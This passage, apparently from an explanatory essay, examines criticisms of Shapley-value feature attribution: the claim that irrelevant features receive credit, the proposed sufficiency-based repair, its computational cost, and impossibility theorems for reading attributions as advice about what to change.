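A defender of Shapley values can answer that relevance depends on which facts are needed to guarantee the output, whereas the Shapley value measures how the output changes, on average, as the facts become known one by one. Until the last sensor turns out to be silent, learning that the alarm is not in maintenance mode doubles the chance that it will sound. The switch is therefore not a null player in this game, and giving it a non-zero value violates none of Shapley's axioms. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge, in discussing earlier criticism of this kind, that some explanation methods aim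 to rank features rather than select a sufficient set.

The sign of the values is also useful. It is positive for the switch, which pushes towards an alarm, and negative for the sensors, which push towards silence. Listing only the features that pushed towards silence therefore gives exactly the three sensors as the explanation for why the alarm stayed silent. Ranking by absolute value is a mistake because it mixes reasons for the outcome with reasons against it.

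Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or making it sound. They also found that in 7,632 of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, so sorting by sign doesn't solve the problem in general.

But relevance has drawbacks as a measure of importance. It is all or nothing, so a feature that determines the output by itself counts the same as one that does so only together with 19 others. It also gives full weight to inputs that never occur in practice. A sufficient set must guarantee the output for every combination of the other features, so a single impossible input, such as a pregnant man, can make a feature relevant.

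The disagreement therefore affects some uses more than others. A lender who tells an applicant "you were refused because of these three facts" suggests that the facts were enough to cause the refusal, and Shapley values don't support that claim. An engineer can't use them to find out which sensor readings guarantee that a machine stays off, either. But the critique identifies no error if the aim is to divide the difference in output between the baseline and the case among the features, because that is what the values do.

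### Does the fault lie in how features are removed?

Marques-Silva and Huang first suggested that the calculation includes coalitions it should leave out. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued instead that there is nothing wrong with using Shapley values in explanations, and that all the known problems come from defining a coalition's payoff as an average output.

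The main fix is to give a coalition the value 1 if its features are sufficient for the output and 0 if they are not. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) uses this definition in a new implementation and notes that each step only requires checking whether a set of fixed features is sufficient. In the alarm example, a coalition has the value 1 only if it contains all three sensors. The switch then has a Shapley value of 0, and each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/3.

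The repaired game gives every relevant feature a positive value and every irrelevant feature a value of exactly 0. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the game is a monotone Boolean function, and a feature's value is the probability that, in a random ordering, adding it to the features before it makes the set sufficient. A relevant feature does this in at least some orderings, while an irrelevant feature never does.

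For a monotone f, the repair may change nothing. Suppose the lender approves the full application, and switching a feature off always replaces it with its least favourable value. If the lender approves when only a coalition's features are on, it also approves whatever values the other features take, so the coalition is sufficient. The repaired game is then identical to f. For an applicant with an income, a home and a guarantor, the original values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 already meet the critics' requirements.

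If the function is not monotone, an irrelevant feature can get the largest Shapley value even with a fixed baseline, which involves no averaging over random replacements. Suppose the baseline for the alarm has maintenance mode on and all three sensors firing. The maintenance switch, which is the irrelevant feature, then contributes 1 when it joins exactly two of the sensors and 0 otherwise. Its value is 1/4, while each sensor gets −1/12.

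Some of the critics' examples do depend on how one defines the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, explain a classifier whose classes are called 0, 1, 4 and 7. The model assigns the case to class 1, which the first of its three features guarantees on its own. The SHAP values are 0 for that feature and 1/12 and −1/2 for the two irrelevant ones, but the calculation treats the class labels as quantities and averages them. If the output is instead 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the values become 1/2, 0 and 0, so only the first feature gets credit. This objection doesn't apply to their other example, which predicts a number, or to the count over four-feature functions, which used yes/no outputs.

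The repair also makes payoffs harder to compute. A single query no longer gives a coalition's payoff, because a coalition is sufficient only if every completion of it gives the same output. With 10 of 20 yes/no features fixed, this requires checking 1,024 inputs. For a large black box, sampling can prove that a coalition is not sufficient by finding a counterexample, but can't prove that it is. Having the formula doesn't always make the problem easier. On deterministic decomposable circuits, where ordinary SHAP values take polynomial time, Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute scores that are 0 for exactly the irrelevant features. Létoffé and colleagues also propose small changes to the SHAP software that remove some of the problems and hardly affect its speed.

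Repaired values are sensitive to rare exceptions. If a model with 20 features gives the same answer on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs, the repaired values sum to 1 because the empty coalition does not guarantee that answer, while the ordinary values with uniform replacement are close to 0. Somebody certifying a safety system may want the single exception to count, but in a loan model the exception is more likely to be an input that no applicant will ever submit.

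The critics are still developing the idea. The 2026 overview presents the repaired scores as a link between explanations that select features and those that assign credit. It also mentions a recent controversy over whether the definition of minimal sufficient sets corresponds to abduction in logic, and argues in an appendix that it does.

### What would happen if one feature changed?

A large positive value for income does not imply that losing the income would cost the applicant the loan, although people often read explanations as advice of this kind. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail badly. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. These conditions correspond to Shapley's efficiency and additivity, so the theorem applies to Shapley values.

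By the theorem, a feature can have any value regardless of how the model responds to small changes in that feature. For any choice of value and response, there is a model that responds in exactly that way near the case and to which every complete and linear method assigns that value. A feature can therefore have the same value in two models even though one model's output rises with the feature near the case and the other's falls. A test that uses only the value can do no better than random guessing at telling the two models apart.

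The theorem requires a wide class of possible models and defines "near" by a distance, so it doesn't apply directly to features that are only on or off. The corresponding question for a Boolean f is whether switching off feature i changes the output when all the other features stay on. That comparison is only one of those averaged in φ_i, and its weight is 1/n, so φ_i can be as high as 1 − 1/n even if the output doesn't change. With 20 features and nothing else known about f, only a value above 0.95 guarantees that switching the feature off changes the output from yes to no. The smallest example is AND and OR on two features. Both give each feature a value of 1/2, but switching one feature off changes the output only for AND.

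This affects anyone who uses the values to advise an applicant on what to change, or to check whether a small change in one input changes the model's output. For an on/off feature, they can get the answer directly by switching the feature off and querying the model again. The theorem does not count against using the values to divide an output or to compare average contributions across many cases, since neither use requires predicting the effect of a small change.

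The functions in the proof can be complicated, with many straight pieces joined together, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary models are no safer. It proves that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where these fail. The product expansion shows how groups can help. The pair $x_1x_2$ has coefficient 1 in AND and −1 in OR, so a report that includes the pair distinguishes two rules with identical Shapley values. But 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so any readable report has to leave most of them out.
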